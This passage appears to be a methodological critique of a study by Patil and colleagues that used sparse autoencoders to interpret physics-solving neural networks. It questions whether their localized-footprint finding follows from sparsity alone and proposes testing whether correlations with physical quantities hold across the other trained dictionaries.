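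These dictionaries may have had almost nothing in common. The formula in the first section gives a chance level of about 0.31 for 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, or 0.35 if the activations mostly occupied 100 of those dimensions. The SAEs may also have been undertrained. They had 16,000 training points in batches of 8,192, so 600 passes through the data gave only about 1,200 updates, compared with 20,000 in the vision experiments.

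The stable conclusion was about how localized a latent's effect is. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the temperature curve, Patil and colleagues found the latent whose activation correlated with it best. They subtracted that latent's contribution and measured the smallest share of the space-time grid that contained 80% of the change in the network's output. This footprint averaged 0.32 for SAE latents and 0.59 for principal components. They report that it varied little between networks, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations.

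However, this doesn't test whether the result would hold with a different dictionary. The variation they describe is between networks trained with different seeds, and according to their published procedure, they used only the first of each network's three SAEs for the footprints. The table they cite also gives much larger spreads, from 0.11 to 0.33, though these may include differences between physical quantities.

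The footprints would probably be small with the other SAEs too, simply because the latents are sparse. The network's output is a linear function of the activations that the SAEs reconstruct, so removing a latent changes the output by the latent's activation times a constant. The footprint then depends only on where the latent is active. A sparse latent is inactive over most of the grid, while a principal component is nonzero almost everywhere. Another kind of sparse dictionary, with a linear encoder, had an average footprint of 0.34 and beat the SAE on three of the six equations. Under Patil and colleagues' definition, randomly chosen control latents also had smaller footprints than the selected ones on four of the six equations.

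Repeating the analysis with another dictionary is thus informative only if the result could have contradicted the conclusion. The correlations with physical quantities would make a better test, because sparsity alone doesn't explain them. In one network, a latent had a 0.95 correlation with a coordinate that moves with the wave. Patil and colleagues could check whether the second and third SAEs for that network, which they have already trained, also contain such a latent.
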